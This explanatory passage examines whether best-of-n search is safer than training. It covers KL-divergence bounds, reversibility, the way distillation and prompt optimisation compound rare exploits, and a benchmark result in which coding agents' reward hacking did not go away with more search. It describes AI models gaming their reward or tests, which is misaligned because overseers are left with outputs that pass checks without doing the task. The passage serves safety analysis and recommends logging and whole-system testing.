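One argument that search is safer than training is that search can shift outputs only so far from the base model. In best-of-n sampling, a fixed n caps both the KL divergence from the base model and how much more likely any response can become. If the base model writes a certain exploit once in a million responses, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, whereas training could make it routine.

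Search is also easy to reverse. A developer who discovers a problem can set n to 1 and immediately return to the original model. The program can save all the candidates and their scores, so a person can see how the reward model ranked them. An exploit found on one query doesn't carry over to the next.

But the limit on divergence provides little protection against an error close to the base model. With proxy B in the five-response example, best-of-4 lowers true reward from 0.31 to 0.05 while moving only 0.49 nats. Wahi uses a standard inequality to show that if the proxy's error varies by at most M points between responses, a method that moves d nats changes the average error by at most M√(d/2). For best-of-n, this bound is 0.56M at n = 4 and 0.96M at n = 16. From n = 20 it exceeds M, which the change can never exceed. The same bound applies to a trained model with the same divergence, so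 it isn't an advantage specific to fixed weights.

Rare exploits also become common once n is large enough, as in the earlier example where best-of-256 raised their share from 1 to 92 percent. *SpecBench* tested whether coding agents eventually overcome such failures by searching more. More search did not reliably remove reward hacking, and the most severe cases often got worse.

After distillation, a developer can no longer undo the effects of search by turning selection off. In the same example, a model that learned to copy best-of-16 perfectly would write exploits in 15 percent of its single responses. If the developer then used best-of-16 on the distilled model, the share would reach 92 percent, the same as with best-of-256 on the original. Each stage stays within best-of-16's limit relative to the model it samples from, but that limit is not guaranteed to hold relative to the original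 model.

An optimised prompt can start the same chain by making an exploit more common, which selection and distillation then amplify. Even without distillation, a system with fixed weights can accumulate changes in its stored prompts, shared memory or scorer settings. Fixed weights make a failure easier to reverse, as long as nobody trains on the selected responses, but they don't make any single answer more trustworthy. Wahi recommends recording the candidates, the prompt and scorer versions, and the origin of all training data. Wahi also recommends testing the combined system even when each part has passed its own tests.
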